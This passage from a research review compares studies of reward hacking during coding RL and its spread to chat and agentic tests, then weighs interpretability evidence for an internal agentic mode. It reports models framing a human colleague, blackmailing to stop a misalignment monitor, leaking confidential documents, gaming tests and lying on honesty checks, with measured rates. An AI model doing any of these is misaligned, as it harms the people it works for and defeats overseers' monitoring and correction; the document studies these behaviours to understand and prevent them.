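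- In Frame Colleague, the model is a trading assistant. It learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI trading program if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it has the opportunity to fabricate a violation.
- In Monitor Disruption, the company is about to install a system that can detect misalignment in the model, which has information it could use for blackmail to stop this.

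The table gives the share of misaligned responses in selected runs.

| Model | Hack described in | Open questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Prompt | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
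| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Both | 4.4% | 10.5% | 3.0% | 71.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, run 2 | Both | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% |

The high rates come mostly from one test, Frame Colleague. In the first Olmo 7B run with documents, the average over all six tests was 12.8 percent, but it would have been 2.4 percent without Frame Colleague. The published averages also imply that the two tests without separately published rates added almost nothing in these runs.

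The results also do not divide neatly between chat and agentic tests. With documents and the prompt, Olmo 7B framed its colleague in 71 percent of runs but tried to disrupt the monitor in only 3 percent, below its 10.5 percent rate on the alignment questions. gpt-oss-20b tried to disrupt the monitor more often than it framed its colleague. The kind of misdeed available in a scenario seems to matter at least as much as whether the model can act.

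Olmo 7B's rates also need to be compared with a baseline. Golechha and colleagues gave some models the same training with the loopholes closed, and the 7B model still drifted slightly towards misalignment. The rise on Frame Colleague was nevertheless significant in both Olmo models trained with documents.

In the RL-only study, rates were near zero on the same six tests. Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption, but it also did so before training. Khursheed and colleagues used a different agentic test, in which a model can, for example, leak confidential documents. Character training alone raised the rate of harmful actions from 2.4 percent in gpt-oss-20b to 9.6 percent in the assigned-rules version. Learning to hack then made these actions slightly more frequent in the models.

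In the assigned-rules model, lying on an honesty test rose from 18.6 to 29.4 percent after the model learned to hack. But it also rose to 25.2 percent when the model trained instead on bug-fixing tasks that were not deliberately hackable, so most of the increase may come from other effects of training.

### Descriptions of the hack

The studies agree more closely on the same model. In Golechha and colleagues' prompted setting, learning to hack barely raised misalignment in gpt-oss-120b, and the RL-only team found almost no misalignment in that model. Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies therefore reflects a difference between Olmo and gpt-oss. OpenAI had already finished post-training the gpt-oss models, while the Olmo models started from earlier stages of development.

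But finished post-training does not always protect a model from misalignment. The RL-only team made both of its models broadly misaligned by fine-tuning them on bad examples. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also a finished chat model, on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and described the hacks in the system prompt. By the end, the runs that learned to hack did so nearly 100 percent of the time, and their misalignment scores had clearly risen. Runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise.

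Their score is the average of Frame Colleague, Monitor Disruption and eight kinds of misbehaviour in simulated conversations and tasks. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent the spread by first training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. When questioned, the model approved of hacking, but the four runs that followed scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents. Nine runs can be divided into groups of five and four in 126 ways, so chance alone would put the four highest scores in the document group with a probability of 1/126, or about 0.8 percent.

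Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an association between hacking and misalignment that the model already had. The documents also raised its score on Monitor Disruption before any RL. Golechha and colleagues found that documents alone made Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b more misaligned. Some of the bad behaviour in models trained on documents may therefore come from the documents rather than from what the models later learned by hacking.

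Llama became misaligned with only a prompt, so the spread does not require documents. Prompts and documents may both have an effect because they describe the hack. A model told that a trick is cheating might connect it with other bad behaviour, while a model that discovers the trick during training might learn it as just another technique. The two studies without such descriptions found little or no broad misalignment, which fits this explanation, but they also used different models and more varied tasks.

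Golechha and colleagues' Olmo results only partly fit this. On Frame Colleague, documents led to higher rates than the prompt in the 7B model (39 and 65 percent, versus 18 percent), but not in the 32B model (15 and 25 percent, versus 27 percent). The starting checkpoints also differed between the two settings.

A model that learns to hack when the prompt forbids it also learns to disobey, which could make it more misaligned in other settings. The RL-only team tested this by adding a severe warning against hacking partway through training. Hacking dropped briefly and then recovered, and the models became no more misaligned on other tests. But the models had already learned to hack before they saw the warning, so a warning from the start might have had a different effect.

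The studies' results on inoculation prompting also conflict. Giving Llama permission to hack during training prevented broad misalignment, but Golechha and colleagues found their highest misalignment rates on the two agentic tests in Olmo 7B runs with inoculation prompts.

### Model size

Model size does not explain the differences in any simple way. The larger of Golechha and colleagues' Olmo models had a higher rate on Frame Colleague than the smaller one with the prompt, but a lower rate with documents.

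Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied the effect of model size in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on conversations rather than code. Half of the simulated users gave high ratings to answers that encouraged a harmful choice or flattered their political views. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the others. The table gives the rank correlation between this difference and model size.

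| Setting | Correlation with size |
|---|---|
| Life coaching | −0.84 |
| General advice | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models exploited users less in life coaching and more in the other two settings. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to features such as the model's assigned role and how openly the prompt indicates which users are easily influenced. Eleven models from a few families are a small sample, and size is confounded with other differences between the families. But both trends appeared in the same 11 models, so a developer cannot assume that a larger model will better resist a bad reward.

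### The formats in safety training

Developers also control which formats their safety training covers. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), nearly all of the environments Anthropic used to train Claude 4 to be harmless were conversations without tools. That training had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agentic tests with opportunities for blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

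The team then added tool definitions to these conversations and varied the system prompts, but kept the users' requests the same and chose tools that didn't help answer them. Training on the altered conversations substantially reduced misalignment in the agentic tests. This suggests that the context around a request affects how well safety training generalizes, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the varied prompts.

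Safety training on chats without tools can also carry over to agentic tests. In the same work, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of ordinary chat in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. This lowered the average rate of misbehavior on the three agentic tests from 22 to about 1 percent. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests lowered it only to 15 percent.

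The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The rate was 19 percent when the team skipped having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution more closely. Chat-only safety training can therefore fail because it contains too little ethical reasoning, not only because it contains no tools.

### Three patterns of spread

The experiments suggest three patterns, which predict different rates of misbehaviour after a model has learned to hack in coding tasks:

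| Pattern | Coding tasks | Chat | Agentic tasks outside coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The habit stays in its format | High | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| It spreads everywhere | High | Raised | Raised |
| Safety training in chat suppresses it only there | High | Raised, then lowered | Raised, and still high |

The RL-only study and Khursheed and colleagues' results mostly support the first pattern. Their models hacked in unfamiliar coding tasks but showed little or no broad misalignment. "Format" is a loose term here, since hacking also appeared without tools and, to a lesser extent, in written tasks.

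Researchers can also deliberately train a model to confine a behaviour to one format. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised it for answering the plain versions. Harmful answers to held-out rewritten requests rose from 8 to 82 percent, while those to plain requests barely increased. When they used a different cue, the trained model answered 96 percent of harmful requests with the cue and less than 1 percent without it, but midway through training it had answered up to a third of those without it. The model seems to have first learned to answer harmful requests more broadly, and then, under the penalties, to answer only those with the cue.

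Jose and Stastny's Llama runs come closest to the second pattern, because learning to hack raised misalignment across a variety of tests unrelated to coding. Golechha and colleagues' Olmo 7B runs show a weaker version of it, with some misaligned answers in chat and many in one agentic test. Even where misalignment spread, it varied widely between tests.

For the third pattern, Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found misalignment that depended on context after later safety training. The training eliminated the misalignment on chat-like tests but left up to 70 percent of it on some agentic tests. Testing only after safety training could not reveal whether the misalignment had been removed from chat or had never appeared there.

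Khursheed and colleagues provide experimental evidence for the same pattern. During the hacking training, they added single-turn questions and rewarded answers that followed the constitution, including its rule against gaming evaluations. The control used the same number of ordinary chat requests instead. On School of Reward Hacks tasks, which are single-turn requests like the added questions, the assigned-rules model hacked 26 percent of the tasks and the value-grounded model 24 percent, compared with 37 percent for both in the control. On the coding problems, both models hacked at least as often as in the control.

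These questions made up only about a quarter of the tokens in each training step, and every coding task rewarded hacking. More questions or a weaker reward for hacking might have changed the result. Khursheed and colleagues also suggest teaching the rule in multi-turn tasks with tools, which would test whether the format was the obstacle.

The low chat rates in Golechha and colleagues' study need another explanation, because the models had no safety training after they learned to hack. Their earlier instruction tuning may have preserved their behavior in ordinary conversation. The tests also differ in incentive, since the model can gain a larger role by lying in Frame Colleague but has nothing to gain in most chat questions. Presenting the same dilemma once as a chat question and once with working email tools would separate the effect of the format from that of the incentive.

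## Whether models have an internal agentic mode

A model may behave differently in chat and in agentic tests because it enters a distinct internal state when it acts through tools. This agentic mode would control many of its behaviours at once. Most of the evidence so far supports weaker claims that are easy to confuse with this one.

### Five claims of rising strength

| Claim | What would support it |
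|---|---|
| Activations differ when tools are present | Any comparison of activations with and without a tool schema |
| A compact direction carries the difference | A direction that separates new prompts with tools from new prompts without them |
| Changing the direction changes behaviour | Steering that alters tool calls more than a random vector does |
| Changing it alters many behaviours together | Steering that also alters refusal, planning and tone |
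| The same state arises whatever the cue | A schema, a system prompt and an agentic task that each produce it |

The weakest claim, that a tool schema changes the model's activations, is trivially true, since changing a word in the user's request would also change them. A direction that separates prompts with a schema from prompts without one might only encode whether a schema is present. If steering along that direction makes the model call a tool, the direction affects the decision to call a tool, but it may not affect anything else.

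An agentic mode would need breadth, meaning that many behaviours change together, and cue independence, meaning that different cues lead to the same state. Aeroplane mode on a phone has both properties, because one setting turns off several radios and the owner can switch it on from a menu or with a button.

### A crossed design

To distinguish an agentic mode from other explanations, a researcher could vary the tool schema and the content of the conversation separately. The earlier messages might record an attempt to repair a program or a casual chat about the same program, each with and without a schema. The final request would stay the same, and filler text could replace the missing schema to keep the prompts equal in length. The researcher would count behaviours other than tool calls, because a model without a schema has no tools to call.

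The table gives invented results for two of them: the percentage of harmful requests the model refuses and the percentage of answers that open with a plan.

| Schema | Content | One mode: refusals, plans | Several mechanisms: refusals, plans | Token recognition: refusals, plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Conversational | 90, 10 | 90, 10 | 90, 10 |
| Present | Conversational | 70, 40 | 50, 10 | 50, 70 |
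| Absent | Agentic | 60, 55 | 90, 70 | 90, 10 |
| Present | Agentic | 50, 70 | 50, 70 | 50, 70 |

If there is one mode, and *m* is how strongly it is active (0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 from top to bottom), then refusals are 90 − 40*m* and plans are 10 + 60*m*. Refusals therefore fall as plans rise, in a fixed ratio, whichever cue is responsible. If there are several mechanisms, refusal might depend on the schema and planning on the content. A model that recognises only the schema's tokens, and ignores the content, should return to normal behaviour if the prompt describes the same tools in unfamiliar wording.

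All three accounts give the same numbers in the top and bottom rows, so comparing ordinary chat with an ordinary agent cannot distinguish the accounts. That comparison changes the schema and the content together.

Even behaviours that move in step could have separate mechanisms that happen to respond to the same cues, so the researcher would also need to intervene. Let h̄ be the average activation in one of the four conditions:

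d_schema = h̄(schema, conversational) − h̄(no schema, conversational)

d_content = h̄(no schema, agentic) − h̄(no schema, conversational)

If the model has a single agentic mode, adding either d_schema or d_content in a conversation without tools should make it refuse less and plan more, with the same ratio between the two effects. If there are several mechanisms, as in the invented example, d_schema would change only refusal and d_content would change only planning.

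*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design to study whether models distinguish tests from real use. It builds its probes from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in framing, and tests the probes on four other datasets. In five of six models, the probe worked best in the middle to late layers at the last prompt token. In a Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters, it was near chance at that token in all but the first few layers, so the researchers also averaged its score over the whole prompt. A search for an agentic mode should also check several positions, since a failure at the last token would not prove that the mode is absent.

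### The same conversations as dialogue and as tool calls

In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the same conversations as plain dialogue and as native tool calls, using Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The tasks were pursuing social goals, giving emotional support, persuading a partner to donate part of a $2 payment, and negotiating prices as a buyer. Other language models played the partners. The main experiment had 15,678 conversations.

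In the dialogue version, the partner's replies arrived as user messages, and the software dropped the model's earlier reasoning. In the tool version, the model spoke by calling a tool named `interact`, received the partner's reply as the tool's result, and kept its earlier reasoning in context. The goals, partners and permitted actions were the same in both versions.

The table compares the two versions with thinking switched on. The buyer's margin is 1 at the buyer's target price and 0 if the price is midway between the two sides' targets or there is no deal.

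| Outcome | Qwen, dialogue | Qwen, dialogue with reasoning kept | Qwen, tool calls | DeepSeek, dialogue | DeepSeek, tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social goal score | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 | 8.09 | 8.41 |
| Emotional support, 0 to 4 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| Donation | $0.68 | $0.67 | $0.76 | $0.67 | $0.69 |
| Buyer's margin | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

The tool version had the best average on every outcome, although DeepSeek's gain in donations was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The models also used 42.0 to 81.5 percent fewer reasoning tokens per decision and repeated fewer phrases from their earlier reasoning. In the social scenarios, Qwen chose to end the conversation 77.9 percent of the time, up from 52.4, and DeepSeek did so 73.6 percent of the time, up from 41.9.

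We would expect a mode to produce this many changes at once, but the two versions differ in the label on the partner's replies, the output instructions and the treatment of earlier reasoning, as well as in the schema. The control that kept earlier reasoning suggests that keeping it does not by itself explain Qwen's gains. DeepSeek, which keeps earlier reasoning only when it has tools, has no such control.

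Another possible explanation is the label itself. Post-training teaches a model to help the user, so it may concede more to a seller whose messages carry the user label than to one whose messages are returned as tool results. Among negotiations that reliably ended in a deal, opening offers in the tool version were lower by 3.7 percent of the listing price on average, and agreed prices were 2.0 percent lower. A weaker tendency to accommodate the partner could explain these lower prices, but it would less easily explain the better emotional support.

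Some of the changes may also cause others; for example, a low opening offer can lead to a better price. Chen, Lin and colleagues did not examine activations, and say identifying the cause would require targeted interventions or analysis of the models' internals. Their study covers only the two conditions in the crossed design that have conversational content.

### Agentic content and the model's tone

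In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the content instead. They collected 57 long sessions from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI and copied the context at various points. They told the model to set the coding task aside and asked an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. After a real session, a model that would normally say it has no preferences might answer "Python" and give reasons.

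For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. Another model rated how closely each answer matched the usual assistant tone, from 0 to 3. With one session as the context, 17 of 23 models had an average rating at least 0.30 points lower than after filler. Across all the models, the change in average rating ranged from a drop of 0.83 to a rise of 0.15. The drop was often present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily.

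Shuffled and unrelated sessions lowered the ratings by similar amounts, so the effect does not depend on one session's history. But comparing coding sessions with filler cannot rule out that a long chat about gardening would also make a model more willing to state preferences, because filler is not much like conversation. The main ratings cover only five questions about the model as a programmer. With all 25 questions in the test, the effect was smaller in 22 of the 23 models.

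Ding and colleagues restored the usual tone in nearly all the models they measured by inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and showed the expected style of answer. Results with placebo exchanges suggest the inserted exchange works partly as a general reset of tone. The researchers do not assume the drift in tone reflects a change in a latent state.

### The Assistant Axis

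Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction that affects several behaviours, though it separates characters, not chat from tool use. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five system prompts. The researchers averaged the activations over responses in which the model had taken on the role, and defined

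Assistant Axis = average activation as the default Assistant − mean of the role averages.

A high reading along this direction means the model is close to its default character. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to claim a human or invented identity, and strong steering gave Llama and Gemma a mystical, poetic style. Without steering, prompts that assign a harmful character produced harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time, and steering towards the Assistant reduced that rate.

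The researchers also limited how far the reading could fall. If *v* is the axis with length 1 and τ is the lowest permitted reading, the rule at each chosen layer is

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

With τ = 3, a reading of 1 gives a minimum of −2, so the rule adds 2*v* and raises the reading to 3. It leaves a reading of 5 unchanged. When applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama, the rule cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on four ability tests.

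Different cues can also lower the reading. Role prompts lower it, as did conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature, although nobody had assigned a role in those conversations. However, similar readings do not necessarily mean that the model is in the same state. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role produced more harmful answers.

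The reading also depends heavily on the latest user message. A statistical model given only that message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the reading of the next response. This looks more like a response to each message than a state that persists once the language model enters it, although successive messages in a conversation tend to be similar.

The conversations had no tools. Those about coding kept the models near the Assistant end of the axis, whereas the real coding sessions in *ContextEcho* moved answers away from the usual assistant tone. Long agent sessions may have an effect that short coding chats lack, or the axis and the tone ratings may measure different things. Measuring the axis during the *ContextEcho* sessions would help distinguish these explanations.

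### A mode for playing characters

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) also studies characters but looks for individual features. It compares Gemma-3-4B as the default Assistant, as one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog), and as the author of a story. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features.

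To rule out features that merely recognized specific tokens, they reworded the prompts, for instance replacing "You are" with "Respond as". They kept a feature found at the boundary between turns only if it stayed active in at least 40 percent of samples under each rewording. They then steered the model along each remaining feature and had another language model describe the effects.

Some features separate the detached Assistant from immersed roleplay or storytelling, which the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode. Models sometimes also entered this mode in ordinary Assistant conversations when the user expressed strong emotion, and then became theatrical. Gemma entered it at once, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns.

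The roleplayed characters, unlike characters in stories, kept a core of features associated with the Assistant. An agentic mode might similarly add to the Assistant without replacing it. This study did not test tool use, but its method would suit the crossed design, with tool descriptions reworded instead of roles.

### Directions for calling tools

The best causal evidence about tool use concerns the decision to call a tool. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) gave five models a search tool, a calculator and a Python tool. They ranked questions by how likely the model was to open a call, then took the average activation for the questions most likely to prompt a call and subtracted the average for those least likely to. Subtracting twice this vector from the model's activations stopped all calls in all five models. Adding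 twice the vector raised the call rate to 100 percent in four models and to 82 percent in Qwen3-4B.

In Qwen3-4B, the same vector also suppressed calls to six tools that were not used to fit it, including email and translation. For five of the six, it worked better than a vector fitted to that tool. The vector affects whether the model calls a tool but has little effect on which tool it chooses. When the vector was added, 99 percent of calls on arithmetic questions still went to the calculator, and 90 percent of calls on string and date tasks went to Python.

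That direction does not fully determine the decision either. The researchers set the activation's value along it to the same number for every question. Even at three standard deviations above the average, Qwen3-4B called a tool only 16 percent of the time, while Gemma-4-E4B called one 100 percent of the time at two. Qwen3-4B's activations must therefore contain other information that affects whether it calls a tool.

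The same team reports less overlap between tools in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026). Five Llama and Mistral models began each step with a heading marking it as reasoning, writing code, searching or asking the user. For each tool, the researchers subtracted the average activation at its heading from the average at the reasoning heading. The resulting vectors for different tools had cosine similarities of 0.32 to 0.64.

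Those similarities are weak evidence of a common tool-use state, because each vector contains a reasoning average. Suppose *r*, *a* and *b* are the averages for reasoning, code and search, and that they have equal length and are at right angles to one another. Then

cos(r − a, r − b) = |r|² / (√2|r| · √2|r|) = 0.5,

even though *a* and *b* have nothing in common. The real reasoning averages came from partly different examples, so 0.5 is only a rough guide, but the published values lie on both sides of it.

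*Controlling Tool Use* also shows why a successful probe would not be enough. In Llama-3.1-70B, a trained probe separated code headings from reasoning headings almost perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Steering along the probe's direction left an average of 1.235 tool calls per mathematics problem, while steering along the difference of averages left 0.235. A probe that recognises agentic prompts perfectly might likewise have found a direction with little influence on behaviour.

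### Testing whether different cues produce the same state

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of a test for cue independence. It fits a direction for each of five biases by contrasting explicit instructions for and against the bias, then replaces the instructions with stored memories about the user. For all five biases, biased memories moved the activations further along the matching direction than the comparison memories did. This shows that two cues can push activations in the same direction, but not that they produce the same overall state, since activations can differ in many other ways.

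The evidence from tool use is mixed. In *Controlling Tool Use*, the code vector fitted on headings still removed 63.9 percent of calls when Llama-3.1-8B wrote its actions as JSON, and it still worked when the heading was renamed. This rules out the simplest form of token recognition. But a vector fitted on JSON removed only 15.5 percent of calls under headings. These tests cover one model and one subject.

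Rodríguez and colleagues report refusal rates that are evidence against a shared agentic mode. If an agentic system prompt and a tool schema activated the same mode, the prompt alone should have reduced refusals as the schema did, but in most models it barely reduced them. The prompt may have been too weak a cue, since it encouraged the models to use tools that did not exist.

### Grading the evidence

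A dash means that the study provides no direct evidence for the claim.

| Study | Comparison | Activations differ | Compact direction | Changes behaviour | Many behaviours together | Same state from different cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Lin and colleagues | Dialogue or tool calls | – | – | – | Suggestive, behaviour only | – |
| Ding and colleagues | Coding session or filler | – | – | – | Suggestive, behaviour only | – |
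| *Tunable Tool-Call Rates* | High or low tendency to call | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Partly: new tools |
| *Controlling Tool Use* | Reasoning or tool heading | Yes | One per tool | Yes | – | Partly: new formats |
| Gong and colleagues | Call or answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, less in long conversations | – | Partly: new tools and wording |
| Gupta and colleagues | Refusal signal in chat or with tools | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly: refusing and calling | – |
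| *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift* | Biased or other memories | Yes | Yes | – | – | Partly: narrow biases |
| Lu and colleagues | Assistant or other character | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Danilov and colleagues | Assistant or immersed character | Yes | Several features | Yes | Partly | Partly |

The best evidence for a broad internal mode comes from Lu and colleagues, but it concerns which character a model plays. The studies that show control over tool use measured little besides tool calls.

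### The case for a mode

The dialogue experiment is the best behavioural evidence for an agentic mode. Changing the format improved outcomes on four dissimilar tasks, shortened the models' reasoning and made them more likely to end a conversation. A visible tool schema also weakened refusal in Rodríguez and colleagues' prose-only condition, so it affects more than whether a model calls a tool.

Post-training could plausibly produce an agentic mode. Training for agents repeatedly combines tool schemas with explicit goals and sequences of actions, so a network could learn one signal for all three. The Assistant Axis shows that a single direction can affect several of a language model's behaviours. Refusing requests and calling tools also seem connected, since restoring the refusal signal in Gupta and colleagues' experiments often stopped the model from calling any tool.

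The best argument against an internal agentic mode is that one cue can trigger several habits. If training examples with tools contain short reasoning and end when the task is done, a model could learn each habit separately. Both would then appear whenever a schema is present, with no common internal state between the schema and the behaviour. The link between refusing and calling may be equally narrow, because a model that refuses usually has no reason to call a tool. To answer this argument, a researcher would have to produce all of these changes together in ordinary dialogue by altering one internal state.

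### The case for several mechanisms

Interventions have mostly had specific effects. The vector in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates* affects whether a model calls a tool much more than which tool it chooses, while Wu and colleagues changed which tool the model chose by using tool-specific vectors. Gong and colleagues found that even the tendency to call a tool comes from separate parts of the scaffold.

Refusal does not follow the same pattern in every model. Gupta and colleagues found that tools hardly lowered the refusal signal in Llama-3.1-70B. In the dialogue experiment, some changes could be due to the label on the partner's replies and others to the output instructions.

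The best reply is that many of these experiments could not have found a mode. To obtain a tool-call vector, researchers subtract prompts that lead to an answer from prompts that lead to a call, and both groups contain a schema. Suppose the schema switches on a mode that adds a vector *g* to every activation, while *c* and *n* are the remaining parts for calling and not calling. The difference is

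(g + c) − (g + n) = c − n,

so the mode cancels out. The resulting vector would look specific to calling whether or not a mode exists. Specific mechanisms could also take a common mode as one of their inputs, much as separate programs on a phone respond to the same setting.

The idea that several mechanisms are involved is still better supported than the idea of a single agentic mode, because it explains the uneven effects of different cues without assuming a state that nobody has measured. The vector d_schema from the crossed design would retain *g*. The case for a mode would become much stronger if adding d_schema to an ordinary conversation shortened the model's reasoning, weakened refusal and made the model more likely to end the exchange, and if adding d_content had the same effects.
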